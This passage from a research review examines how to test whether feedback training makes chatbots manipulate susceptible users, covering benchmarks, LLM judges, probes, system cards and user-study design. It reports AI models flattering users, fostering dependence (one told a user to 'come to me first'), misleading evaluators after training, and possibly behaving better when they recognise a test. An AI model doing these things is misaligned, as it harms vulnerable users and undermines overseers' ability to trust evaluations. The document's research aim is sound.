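That conclusion needs some caution. With only six models, a single rank correlation can easily be off by 0.4 or more. The debate score measures success at changing jurors' minds, while the other scores measure the model's own conduct, so rankings might differ between settings even if models had a stable tendency to manipulate. Most importantly, the rankings come from the conditions that permitted manipulation, and rankings based on unasked behaviour could be either more consistent or less.

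A tester might try to imitate feedback training with a stated incentive, such as writing "user satisfaction is your primary metric" in the prompt. In the sales setting, promising the model up to 100 points per sale barely changed how often it misled buyers. Zaman and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that stated incentives do nothing unless they change the actual rewards. The committee incentive was also only stated, yet it had a clear effect, and in inbox triage a stated metric affected Gemini and Grok about as much as the instructions on manipulation did. Still, telling a model that user satisfaction matters is a poor substitute for training it on user satisfaction.

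DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, sends a model 660 single messages without giving it a goal. The messages are designed to bring out six behaviours, including sycophancy, attempts to keep users attached, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased. These behaviours appeared in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Some of the messages invite the behaviour they test for, for instance by requesting harmful content. Single messages also can't show how a model treats someone over a longer conversation.

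In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem with 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. They gave the eight models no goal and did not tell them they were being tested. In each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 played one of four users, such as a widowed retiree or a student with an ordinary homework question. In most conditions, the user gradually began to treat the chatbot as a person, express affection for it, hand decisions over to it, or do all three. In a control condition, the user did none of these.

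An LLM judge scored each reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user. When the user did all three things, six of the eight models, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored significantly higher than in the control condition. Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who was handing over decisions to "come to me first" because it was always available and asking others took time.

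That reply discourages the user from getting other opinions, so it is fairly close to manipulation. Many high-scoring replies only return affection that the user has offered. Singh and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to pressure from the user, and they note that possessive or sexual behaviour started by the chatbot was outside their scope. They also suggest that later training explains the differences, because models from the same company scored alike regardless of size. That is plausible, but companies also differ in their pretraining data and much else.

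### A test aimed at feedback training

To find out whether feedback training taught a chatbot to exploit susceptible users, researchers need to compare two kinds of user and two checkpoints. Susceptible users here correspond to the gameable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The test could work as follows:

1. Write several hundred scenarios and agree in advance on what sound advice would include. For the unhappy employee, this might be how long their savings would last and how hard it would be to find another job.
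2. Create a susceptible and a resistant version of each user. Keep the facts and the final question identical, and change only the stored notes or a few earlier messages that reveal how the user takes criticism.
3. Take one checkpoint from just before feedback training and one from just after it. Give both the same instructions, memory and sampling settings.
4. Collect many replies for each combination of user and checkpoint. Have people or an LLM judge score them in random order, without seeing the user notes or knowing which checkpoint wrote them.
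5. Subtract the change among resistant users from the change among susceptible ones.

The result is called the difference in differences. Suppose the test finds these rates of manipulative replies:

| User | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 6% | 40% | 34 points |
| Resistant | 4% | 5% | 1 point |

The difference in differences is 34 − 1 = 33 percentage points. This calculation removes the 2-point gap that existed before training, which may have come from pretraining. It also removes the effect of anything that raised both rates equally, such as a warmer style that the judge mistakes for manipulation. With 500 independent replies in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so chance could not explain the result. Many replies to the same few scenarios would give a less reliable estimate, because the result might reflect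 the peculiarities of those scenarios.

The average over all users could easily hide this effect. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate is

before: 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 4% ≈ 4.0%

after: 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%.

More than half of this small rise comes from the one-point increase among resistant users, because there are so many of them. A company that tested both checkpoints on 1,000 typical conversations would include only about 20 susceptible users. Roughly eight of them would receive manipulative replies, up from one. An analyst who didn't look at these users separately would probably miss the change.

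The four rates should always appear alongside the difference in differences, which can mislead on its own. If training raised manipulation from 6% to 36% for susceptible users and from 4% to 34% for resistant ones, the difference in differences would be zero, although the chatbot had become far more manipulative toward both groups. If training instead doubled both rates, to 12% and 8%, it would be 2 points, although the chatbot had not become more selective in relative terms.

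A model may respond to one cue that a user is susceptible to manipulation and ignore another. A negative result would therefore be more convincing if the test used several kinds of cue, including ones that appear only in the user's own writing.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show which part of the training was responsible, because the same stage may have included new conversations, safety examples and several reward signals. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training another copy of the earlier checkpoint on the same conversations with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels shuffled, so that approval no longer depends on what the chatbot wrote. If only the model trained on the real labels learned to exploit susceptible users, the feedback must have taught it to do so.

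### How well LLM judges measure manipulation

These tests produce too many replies for people to read, so most of them rely on LLM judges. Yue and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 1,680 conversations. After adjusting for each rater's scoring habits, they found a correlation of 0.459, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. The tiny p-value shows only that the agreement is unlikely to be zero, though they cite it as strong evidence of reliability. They also told the judge not to give a score of 0 lightly, and to count even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model had planned it. These instructions help the judge catch subtle cases but make its scores a poor measure of how common manipulation is.

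High agreement between judges across different models can also overstate how well they would agree when comparing checkpoints of one model. Singh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 as judges and found a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but among conversations with the same model it averaged 0.47 and was as low as 0.17. The judges largely agreed about which models were worse but much less about which of a given model's conversations were worse. Two checkpoints of one chatbot may be nearly as similar as two conversations with the same model.

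The disagreement affected the conclusions. Singh and colleagues made 24 comparisons, each between one kind of pressure and the control condition, and the judges reached different verdicts on 10 of them. In 7, they disagreed about whether the pressure raised or lowered the score. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 to only 8.9% of replies, compared with 52.4% for Claude, so its scores for the control conversations were already high and had less room to rise. There were no human ratings to show which judge was right.

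Such errors make the effect in the before-and-after test look smaller but can't create one, provided their rates are the same in all four groups. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative replies in every group and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The true rates of 6%, 40%, 4% and 5% would then appear as 14.2%, 38%, 12.8% and 13.5%, and the difference in differences would shrink from 33 points to about 23.

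The test can show a false effect if the judge makes more errors on some groups of replies than on others. Suppose training only made the chatbot gentler with susceptible users, and this raised the judge's false alarm rate for them from 10% to 25%. The test would then show an effect of about 14 points, even though the chatbot had become no more manipulative. People should therefore check the judge on a sample of replies from each of the four groups, instead of validating it once on a mixed set.

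Fixed scoring rules avoid some of these problems where the facts are known. Zaman and colleagues compared each sales answer with a product sheet, and their automatic scoring matched hand labels in all 30 cases they checked. They discarded another automatic scorer, for committee discussions, because it matched people's judgments only 76.9% of the time. A test of medical or financial advice could check whether a reply mentions a particular risk. Such rules can't detect whether a remark is meant to make someone feel guilty.

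### What simulated users can stand in for

A simulated user can supply messages, ratings or a measure of influence. Supplying messages is the least demanding of these uses, although the messages still have to resemble what people write. Singh and colleagues instructed their simulated user to keep escalating after the chatbot objected and never to have a moment of insight. Their test shows how a chatbot responds to a very persistent person, but the rates it produced don't apply to typical users. Researchers comparing two checkpoints can also send both the same prewritten messages, so that differences in the simulated user's behaviour can't affect the result.

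Using a simulated user to measure influence is much more doubtful. In the test by Yue and colleagues, scores for manipulation and for the user's resistance had a correlation of −0.89. This mostly shows that the simulation behaved as designed and that the judge was consistent, rather than that the tactics worked. The simulated user's prompt specified a 30% to 60% probability of wavering when the chatbot targeted its weaknesses, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance in a single response.

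Ratings from simulated users have a different weakness, because language models may not rate answers as people would. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared higher- and lower-voted answers to the same question, using 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It also had language models write answers for different levels of engagement. When asked for more engaging answers, the models added evidence, explanations and explicit steps. On the platforms, popular answers stood out more for emotional appeal and memorable wording, and explicit reasoning was associated with slightly lower engagement.

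Four language models also tried to rank real answers by popularity. Their average correlations with the actual rankings ranged from −0.127 to 0.182, and each picked the most popular of four answers less often than random guessing would have. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the answers' logic, emotional appeal and expression, its ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 with human consensus. Language models may therefore be much better at recognizing an emotional appeal than at predicting how people will react to it.

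If the same is true of chatbot conversations, a simulated user might reward a well-organized argument for quitting a job and undervalue a moving appeal to the employee's courage. An experiment that trained a chatbot on such ratings could underestimate how much emotional manipulation real feedback would encourage. But forum votes differ from a private thumbs-up because they also depend on who saw an answer and when. When Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people a real answer beside an AI-written one, they chose the AI-written answer in 60.4% of the comparisons. Choices in side-by-side tests can differ from votes, so researchers should check the simulated user's ratings against the kind of feedback a company collects.

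### Measures of what happens inside the model

In principle, a probe could detect manipulation that looks innocent in the text. The easiest way to build one is to instruct a model to manipulate in some conversations and advise honestly in others, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. But the probe may learn to recognize the instruction rather than the manipulation. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a probe worked on a sleeper agent but failed on a model trained with a flawed reward, so success on deliberately built examples may not carry over to manipulation that developers did not intend.

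A fairer trial would use a model known to have learned manipulation from feedback, such as one trained on simulated gameable users. The probe would have to identify manipulative replies on topics and tactics absent from its training. It would also need examples of susceptible users who received good advice. Without them, it might respond to signs that the user is vulnerable, which are present in the model's internal activity whatever the model says next. Researchers should also check whether the probe detects anything that a careful reader of the replies would miss.

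Other internal measures track changes in the model's general character. Lu and colleagues (2026), as described by Singh and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the usual assistant persona. Models drifted away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature or when users disclosed emotional distress. Measuring this drift could help researchers choose which conversations to read, but it doesn't measure manipulation. A chatbot playing a pirate at the user's request has presumably left its usual persona without manipulating anyone, and a chatbot can flatter someone into a bad decision while sounding like an ordinary assistant.

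### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether this happened in their tests. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model suspected it was talking to a simulated user, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Reasoning models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded or rewarded. It also cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider such results together with the findings on test recognition.

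A model's ability to recognize tests is a particular problem when training changes it. If the later checkpoint is better at spotting tests and behaves well whenever it spots one, feedback training will appear harmless or even protective. Recognition could also make a model look more manipulative than it is, because the model might treat an artificial scenario as fiction and play a manipulative character that it would never adopt with a real user.

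A model can easily recognize a scenario as a test if stored notes describe someone as "gullible and overly dependent" or if the user states every relevant fact in one tidy paragraph. To make scenarios more realistic, researchers can base them on real conversations, with consent and with identifying details removed. They can also ask each checkpoint how likely each scenario is to be a test, and check whether the difference in differences holds in the scenarios it rates least likely to be tests. They should ask this in a separate run, because asking during the test would alert the model that it may be in one.

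### What system cards report

When AI companies release major models, they publish system cards, which describe the models' abilities and safety test results. The cards cover manipulation, sycophancy and emotional reliance separately and report different tests for each.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of harmful manipulation in which the model, acting as an agent, runs a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic notes that the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. Because the test shows what the model could do for someone running such a campaign, it has little bearing on whether the released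 Claude steers its own users unasked.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes sycophancy in the alignment assessment and reports a marked improvement since Sonnet 4.6. The card for Claude Opus 5 covers user wellbeing among its safeguards and reports results comparable to those of Opus 4.8. These comparisons are useful for customers, but successive models differ in so many ways that an improvement can't be traced to a change in how Anthropic uses feedback.

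OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card. Language models grade whether a reply breaks the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the main score is the share of replies that do not. OpenAI used the test to compare the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on October 3 that was meant to improve safety. The same comparison before and after an update trained on thumbs-up data would be more informative about emergent manipulation, especially if the company reported results for susceptible users separately. The pass rate also depends on how strict the rules are, since replies that make users slightly more dependent without breaking a rule would count as passes.

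Google measures manipulation more directly. According to Kowal and colleagues, its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it had become more effective at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues note that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, with margins of error too wide to rule out chance. They think the model probably did become more effective, but the data are too limited to show whether it did.

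## What a user study has to compare

Finding out whether a chatbot changes what people believe or do requires a study with human participants and a comparison. If an employee is surer about resigning after a month of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or the job may have got worse. Researchers have to estimate what the same employee would have believed, wanted or done otherwise, and that estimate depends on which of several alternatives they compare the chatbot with.

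### Potential outcomes

Suppose the employee rates how sure they are about resigning from 0 to 100. Statisticians would say that the employee has several potential outcomes, which are the rating they would give after a month with the chatbot and the ratings they would give after the same month with each alternative. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) defines a causal effect in one person as a difference between two such outcomes:

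effect = rating with the chatbot − rating with the alternative.

The employee lives through only one version of the month, so nobody can directly observe the chatbot's effect. The effect is also undefined until someone specifies what the chatbot is being compared with. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which causes lung cancer compared with not smoking but prevents it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, a chatbot could make the employee more reckless than a careful friend would but less reckless than an angry online forum.

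Using the employee's own earlier rating as the alternative can misstate the chatbot's effect, because other events can also change the rating. Say they were at 50 before the month and 70 after it, but would have reached 60 anyway because of a bad performance review. The before-and-after difference is 20 points, but the chatbot's effect is 10. Greenland calls the extra 10 points confounding.

If people are randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, the two groups will have had about as many bad reviews, so the comparison group's average rating can be used to estimate what the chatbot group's average would have been without the chatbot. This gives an average effect but doesn't show which individuals the chatbot influenced.

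### Choosing the alternative

| The comparison group gets | What a difference would show | Why feedback training may not be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The chatbot changes people | Any other source of advice might have done the same |
| Static information, such as a leaflet | Conversation adds something to the facts | A chatbot without feedback training can also converse |
| A human adviser | The chatbot influences people more or less than a person would | People and chatbots differ in almost every way |
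| The same model before feedback training | This stage of training changed the model's influence | The stage may have included other data or simply improved the writing |
| The same model trained on other feedback | The kind of feedback matters | This comparison does isolate the kind of feedback, but both versions may manipulate more than an untrained one |

Comparing chatbots with no AI, a leaflet or a human adviser can show that chatbots influence people, which may be what a government needs to know when deciding whether to offer one for careers advice. But it can't show where the influence came from. If the comparison is with no AI, researchers also have to say what people do instead, because they may ask a friend, search the web or do nothing. Greenland describes a similar problem with estimating how long a smoker would have lived without lung cancer. The answer depends on whether the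 man had never smoked or had successful chemotherapy, which would not have treated his heart disease.

To isolate the effect of feedback training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did in their experiment on misleading answers. No evaluator saw the same question twice, so none could reuse a solution learned from one version when judging the other. The evaluators' error rate on the programming task rose from 31.3% before training to 45.7% after it.

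The later re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, which found flaws in the training setup, also shows why a study should include the model from before training. The trained reading model nearly always gave the same letter, but it inherited most of this habit from the starting model, which already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases. Without that comparison, the habit would look like a fault that training introduced.

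Even when a study compares the chatbot with a matched earlier version, people might follow the newer version's advice more just because feedback training made it clearer and more pleasant to read. A third group, using a version trained on shuffled ratings, would help show whether approval itself was responsible.

The alternative is to vary the kind of feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3 8B to advise shoppers, with a language model playing the shoppers and rating the advice. One copy learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the product met their needs. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one copy or the other. Any systematic difference between the groups must come from the timing of the feedback, although the experiment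 cannot show how either copy compares with a model that had no such training.

A label such as "base model" can hide which comparison a study makes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on people's preferences with a base model that Meta had already tuned on its own preference data. The study can show what additional feedback does, but it has no comparison model without feedback training. Each participant also talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which. This is a good way to learn which model people like, but it would be a poor way to measure influence, because if a participant changed their mind, nobody could tell which of the four models had caused it.

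### Two designs from social media

Social media companies faced the same choice of what to compare against years before chatbots became popular. When Twitter introduced a personalized feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts by the time of the analysis, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

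Huszár and colleagues measured how many more people a set of tweets reached in the personalized feed. A score of 0% means that users in both groups were equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means that users with the personalized feed were twice as likely. In Canada, tweets by Liberal politicians scored 43% and those by Conservatives 167%. The largest mainstream party on the right got more amplification than its counterpart on the left in six of the seven countries studied. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

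A chatbot company could copy this design by keeping 1% of its users on a version that never learned from user feedback. It would have to build a new holdout version for each new model, because a version frozen for years would fall behind in other ways too. The company would also have to avoid adjusting the main chatbot in response to the comparison. Twitter used differences between its two groups to improve the personalized feed, so the feed kept changing during the study, partly because of the experiment.

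A newer field experiment suggests that the result can depend on what people used before the study. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X (formerly Twitter) to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the final sample had been using the chronological feed. Among these, people who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

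Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users who later left the algorithmic feed kept following those accounts. However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control they like to have.

Replacing a manipulative chatbot may not undo its effects, so a study that looks only for changes after the replacement could miss them. Suppose a chatbot has spent a year encouraging a user to distrust cautious friends, and researchers then replace it with a version that has had no feedback training. The user's views may stay the same even if the chatbot shaped them, because the user has already lost those friends. Researchers would learn more by studying people who are new to chatbots, although such people may differ from regular users.

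### Telling manipulation from welcome change

A difference between groups isn't evidence of manipulation by itself, because the chatbot may have taught people something. Carroll and colleagues, who study recommenders, flag any change in preferences that departs far from changes they trust, such as the drift that random recommendations would cause. This lets them avoid defining bad changes, though they accept that it will also flag harmless ones. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since random replies would be nonsense. Researchers can use four other kinds of evidence, all imperfect.

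A user study should measure satisfaction again after people learn how the advice turned out, because they can then judge it better. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the two groups were about equally satisfied straight after the conversation, averaging 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Participants then learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement they had been given. Satisfaction with the copy trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other copy's rating stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first copy and 23% for the second.

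Outside a simulated shop, outcomes take longer to appear and depend on luck. An employee may regret resigning on good advice because a recession followed. How long a change of mind lasts is also a poor guide to whether it was welcome, since people forget sound arguments and can hold false beliefs for years. Waiting helps mainly when researchers ask about something that becomes clear in the meantime, such as whether the employee's new job exists.

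Researchers can also explain to participants how their views changed and ask whether they stand by the change. Suppose people who used the feedback-trained chatbot end up 12 points more sure about resigning than people who used the earlier version. The researchers then show both groups the same list of considerations and explain that some chatbots learn from users' ratings and may leave out unwelcome facts. If the gap shrinks to 2 points, most of the change depended on things people did not know. If it stays at 12, participants apparently endorse the change.

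The main objection to relying on a user's endorsement is that the chatbot may have influenced that too. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob comes to believe conspiracy theories, and he would endorse the change. Deferring to a person's earlier views doesn't solve the problem, because a student who once found chemistry boring and now loves it has no reason to defer to their earlier opinion.

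Explaining to participants that a chatbot may have steered them can also distort their answers, because they might reject good advice out of annoyance or defend bad advice out of embarrassment. Giving both groups the same explanation only partly removes this distortion, because the group with more reason to be annoyed may react more strongly.

To better judge whether participants welcomed a chatbot's influence, researchers could ask them before the study which kinds of influence they would accept. Afterwards, similar people who never used the chatbot could read the conversations and judge them. If a participant endorses a change that they had ruled out beforehand and that the outside readers find alarming, the endorsement is weak evidence that the change was welcome.

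**Accuracy.** If the truth is known, researchers can check whether people moved toward it. Wen and colleagues also asked evaluators how confident they were, and found that evaluators were more often confidently wrong about answers from the trained model. Researchers should treat these ratings with caution, because the bonuses for correct judgements gave evaluators no financial reason to report exactly how sure they were.

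Accuracy is harder to influence than endorsement, but it is a less complete measure. No fact settles whether the employee should resign, and a chatbot can manipulate people with true statements or mislead them through ignorance. As a compromise, researchers could test whether people know the facts that a decision depends on. After the conversation, they could ask the employee how many months their savings would last and how long people in their field usually take to find work. If the feedback-trained chatbot leaves people surer about resigning but worse at answering these questions, it probably did not persuade them by informing them.

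**Stated and revealed preference.** Revealed preferences are inferred from what people do with a product, and stated preferences are what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown them, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

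Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. But users said they barely preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and users felt worse about that side after reading them (−0.17).

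A similar audit of a chatbot could mix replies from two versions and ask users which kind they want. If the feedback-trained version keeps people talking longer but they say they would rather have the other version's replies, the feedback-trained version may be exploiting a weakness. But people misreport what they want, sometimes to look sensible to researchers. What they say they want can also be bad for them, such as a chatbot that always agrees with them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But the feed lost mainly posts from the other political side, and the share of tweets attacking that side stayed roughly the same.

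The chronological feed was not a pure baseline either, because the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted. Months of flattery from a chatbot may likewise have influenced the preferences a user states.

### How many people a study needs

The simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could learn to manipulate only a small minority of users. Averaging over all users is a poor way to detect this. Suppose feedback training makes the chatbot 20 points more effective at pushing 2% of users toward resigning and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points.

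A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 61,000.

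The study would need about 122,000 people in total. An experiment the size of the one on X, with 4,965 people, could reliably detect an average effect only if it were at least about 2 points on this scale, five times the effect in the example. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between kinds of user.

Asking for people's ratings before the conversation reduces the required sample size. If ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first rating cuts the sample to about 31,000 people per group. However, the early question may alert people to what the study is about.

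Finding the susceptible users first helps far more. Among them the effect is 20 points, so

n = 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 400 ≈ 25

per group is enough. To find 50 such people when they make up 2% of users, researchers would have to screen about 2,500.

That assumes a perfect screening test, which nobody has. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 80% of susceptible users but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about a quarter of the people it flags would be susceptible, and the average effect among everyone flagged would be 4.9 points. The study would then need about 400 people per group, and researchers would have to screen roughly 12,500 to find them. It would still cost much less than a study without screening. The screening has to happen before random assignment, because if researchers identified susceptible users by their responses to the chatbot under test, they would be selecting people who happened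 to move in the expected direction.

### Dropout and spillover

In long studies, people leave, and a chatbot can affect who stays. Suppose half of each group is cautious and rates resigning at 50, while the other half is bold and rates it at 70. Neither chatbot changes anyone's mind, so both averages should be 60. If one chatbot is so pushy that 40% of its cautious users quit the study, the average among those who remain is

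(0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 50) ÷ 0.8 = 62.5.

The study would report an effect of 2.5 points where there was none, six times the real effect in the power calculation.

Researchers should survey everyone they assigned to a chatbot, including people who stopped using it, and estimate how much the missing answers could change the results. In the experiment on X, 22.7% of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues checked their results with Lee bounds, a method that removes either the highest or the lowest outcomes from the group with fewer dropouts to get a range of possible effects. Keeping participants for years is harder. When Kirk and colleagues went back to the 1,500 people in their original data set two years later, 530 took part. A chatbot study with similar losses could miss the people who came to regret the chatbot's advice.

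Participants may also ignore their assignment. About 85% of those in the experiment on X said they had mostly or always stuck to the assigned feed. Someone assigned to one chatbot can easily use another at home, which would make the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

Spillover has a similar effect. Twitter's holdout users read posts shared by people on the personalized feed, so the feed indirectly influenced them too. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the true effect. The employee may likewise repeat the chatbot's advice to a partner who is in the comparison group, although chatbot users seem more separate than Twitter users. Assigning whole households or workplaces to one version prevents much of this but requires a larger study. With four people per household and a correlation of 0.1 between their ratings, it would need about 30% more participants.

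### Consent and vulnerable people

If researchers tell participants that a chatbot may try to manipulate them, the participants will be on guard, and the study will underestimate the effect on ordinary users. If researchers don't tell them, participants can't agree to the risk. A common compromise is to say that the study compares several versions of a chatbot, explain the full purpose at the end, and let people withdraw their data. This works better when the chatbot might influence a small purchase than when it might influence someone to quit a job, because people can't always reverse a decision after withdrawing their data.

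The power calculation makes the conflict worse, because an informative study needs the fewest participants when it recruits the people whom the chatbot is most likely to harm. Researchers can limit the risk by using fictional purchases or small sums, excluding topics such as self-harm, reading conversations as they happen, and setting stopping rules in advance. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes of purchases to avoid real consequences. Such limits protect participants but leave open whether the chatbot would have the same influence on a decision that matters.

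If a company has already released the feedback-trained chatbot, researchers can offer a safer version to a random group, so that no participant is worse off than an ordinary user. But as the experiment on X shows, removing an influence may not reveal what it did when it was new. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying people who are about to start using the chatbot and giving half of them the safer version, which would expose no one to more risk than they had already chosen.

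### Who can run such a study

University researchers can train both versions of a small open model themselves. Wen, Liang, Kirk and their colleagues did this with models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. This gave them a controlled comparison, but their results don't show what a commercial chatbot has learned from its own users.

Researchers can study a commercial product from outside if they can change what users see. An article from The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. Showing fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts reduced their dislike of the opposing party, and showing more increased it. A similar extension could remove guilt-inducing goodbyes from a companion chatbot's replies for half the participants. That would test whether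 the tactic affects people, but not whether feedback training produced it.

This comparison requires letting real users talk to a checkpoint that the company never released and linking their conversations to survey answers, which only the company can do. It has enough users for the large version of the study, but it would still have to survey them because ordinary usage logs record messages and return visits, not beliefs. Independent researchers avoid the company's influence but have less access to data. For most of their sample, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on participants' own reports of which feed they used, and they note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

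A company that studies its own product has an interest in the result. A team that included Twitter employees and a paid consultant did Twitter's holdout analysis, and still published findings that were politically awkward for the company. It would be safer for outside researchers to register the comparison and analysis in advance, control the random assignment, and have the right to publish whatever they find. The company would supply the checkpoints and keep its users' identities private.

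## What experiments with users have found

No published experiment appears to have tested emergent manipulation directly by comparing how versions of a chatbot from before and after feedback training affect people who bring it their own questions and problems. In the closest experiment, researchers trained a model on real people's ratings but mainly measured how much people liked the resulting model. Most of the other experiments measured beliefs, feelings or choices, but the researchers specified the chatbot's behaviour themselves.

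### More preference training, judged by real users

In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot replies to their own prompts. For the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues used about 68,000 of these ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, through DPO. The other also learned a short code for each rater, which it received along with that person's messages. In 2025, 530 of the raters, from 52 countries, compared both versions with the starting model and with a model that had only a written profile of the user in its instructions.

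Each participant wrote an opening message, picked the best of four replies, chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, and then rated them. They did this four times, on topics that included a public controversy and their own emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Share of trials in which people preferred its first reply | Rating after the chat, compared with the starting model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with the starting model |
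|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Starting model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written profile only | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Participants' ratings and stated prices favoured the same model 72% of the time, but these stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they wrote to it, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time. The version with individual codes received slightly more attention than the starting model, but the version trained on everyone's ratings did not. Selecting models by engagement could therefore lead a company to choose a different chatbot than selecting by ratings. However, how people behave in two minutes with four chat windows is a poor guide to whether they will return a month later.

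Training also changed how the models behaved. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained versions scored higher than the other two models by 0.50 points for sycophancy, 0.46 for specificity, and 0.63 for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a companion rather than a tool. The trained versions' first replies were also about a quarter longer, and people tended to choose longer replies.

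With length held constant, a one-point increase in how specific a model's replies were went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the models suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to the trained versions' ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7, out of a total advantage of about 7 points over the other two models. These are rough estimates based on correlations. The team also repeated GPT-5.4's scoring to check its consistency, but this doesn't show that people would agree with the scores. Still, the results suggest that people mostly rewarded longer and more concrete answers, and that sycophancy contributed less.

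This is good evidence about the cause of sycophancy because the ratings came from real people and the starting model provides a matched comparison. It probably understates the total effect of preference training, since the starting model had already been through some. However, an extra half point of sycophancy does not meet the working definition of manipulation, and nobody measured whether the trained versions changed what participants believed.

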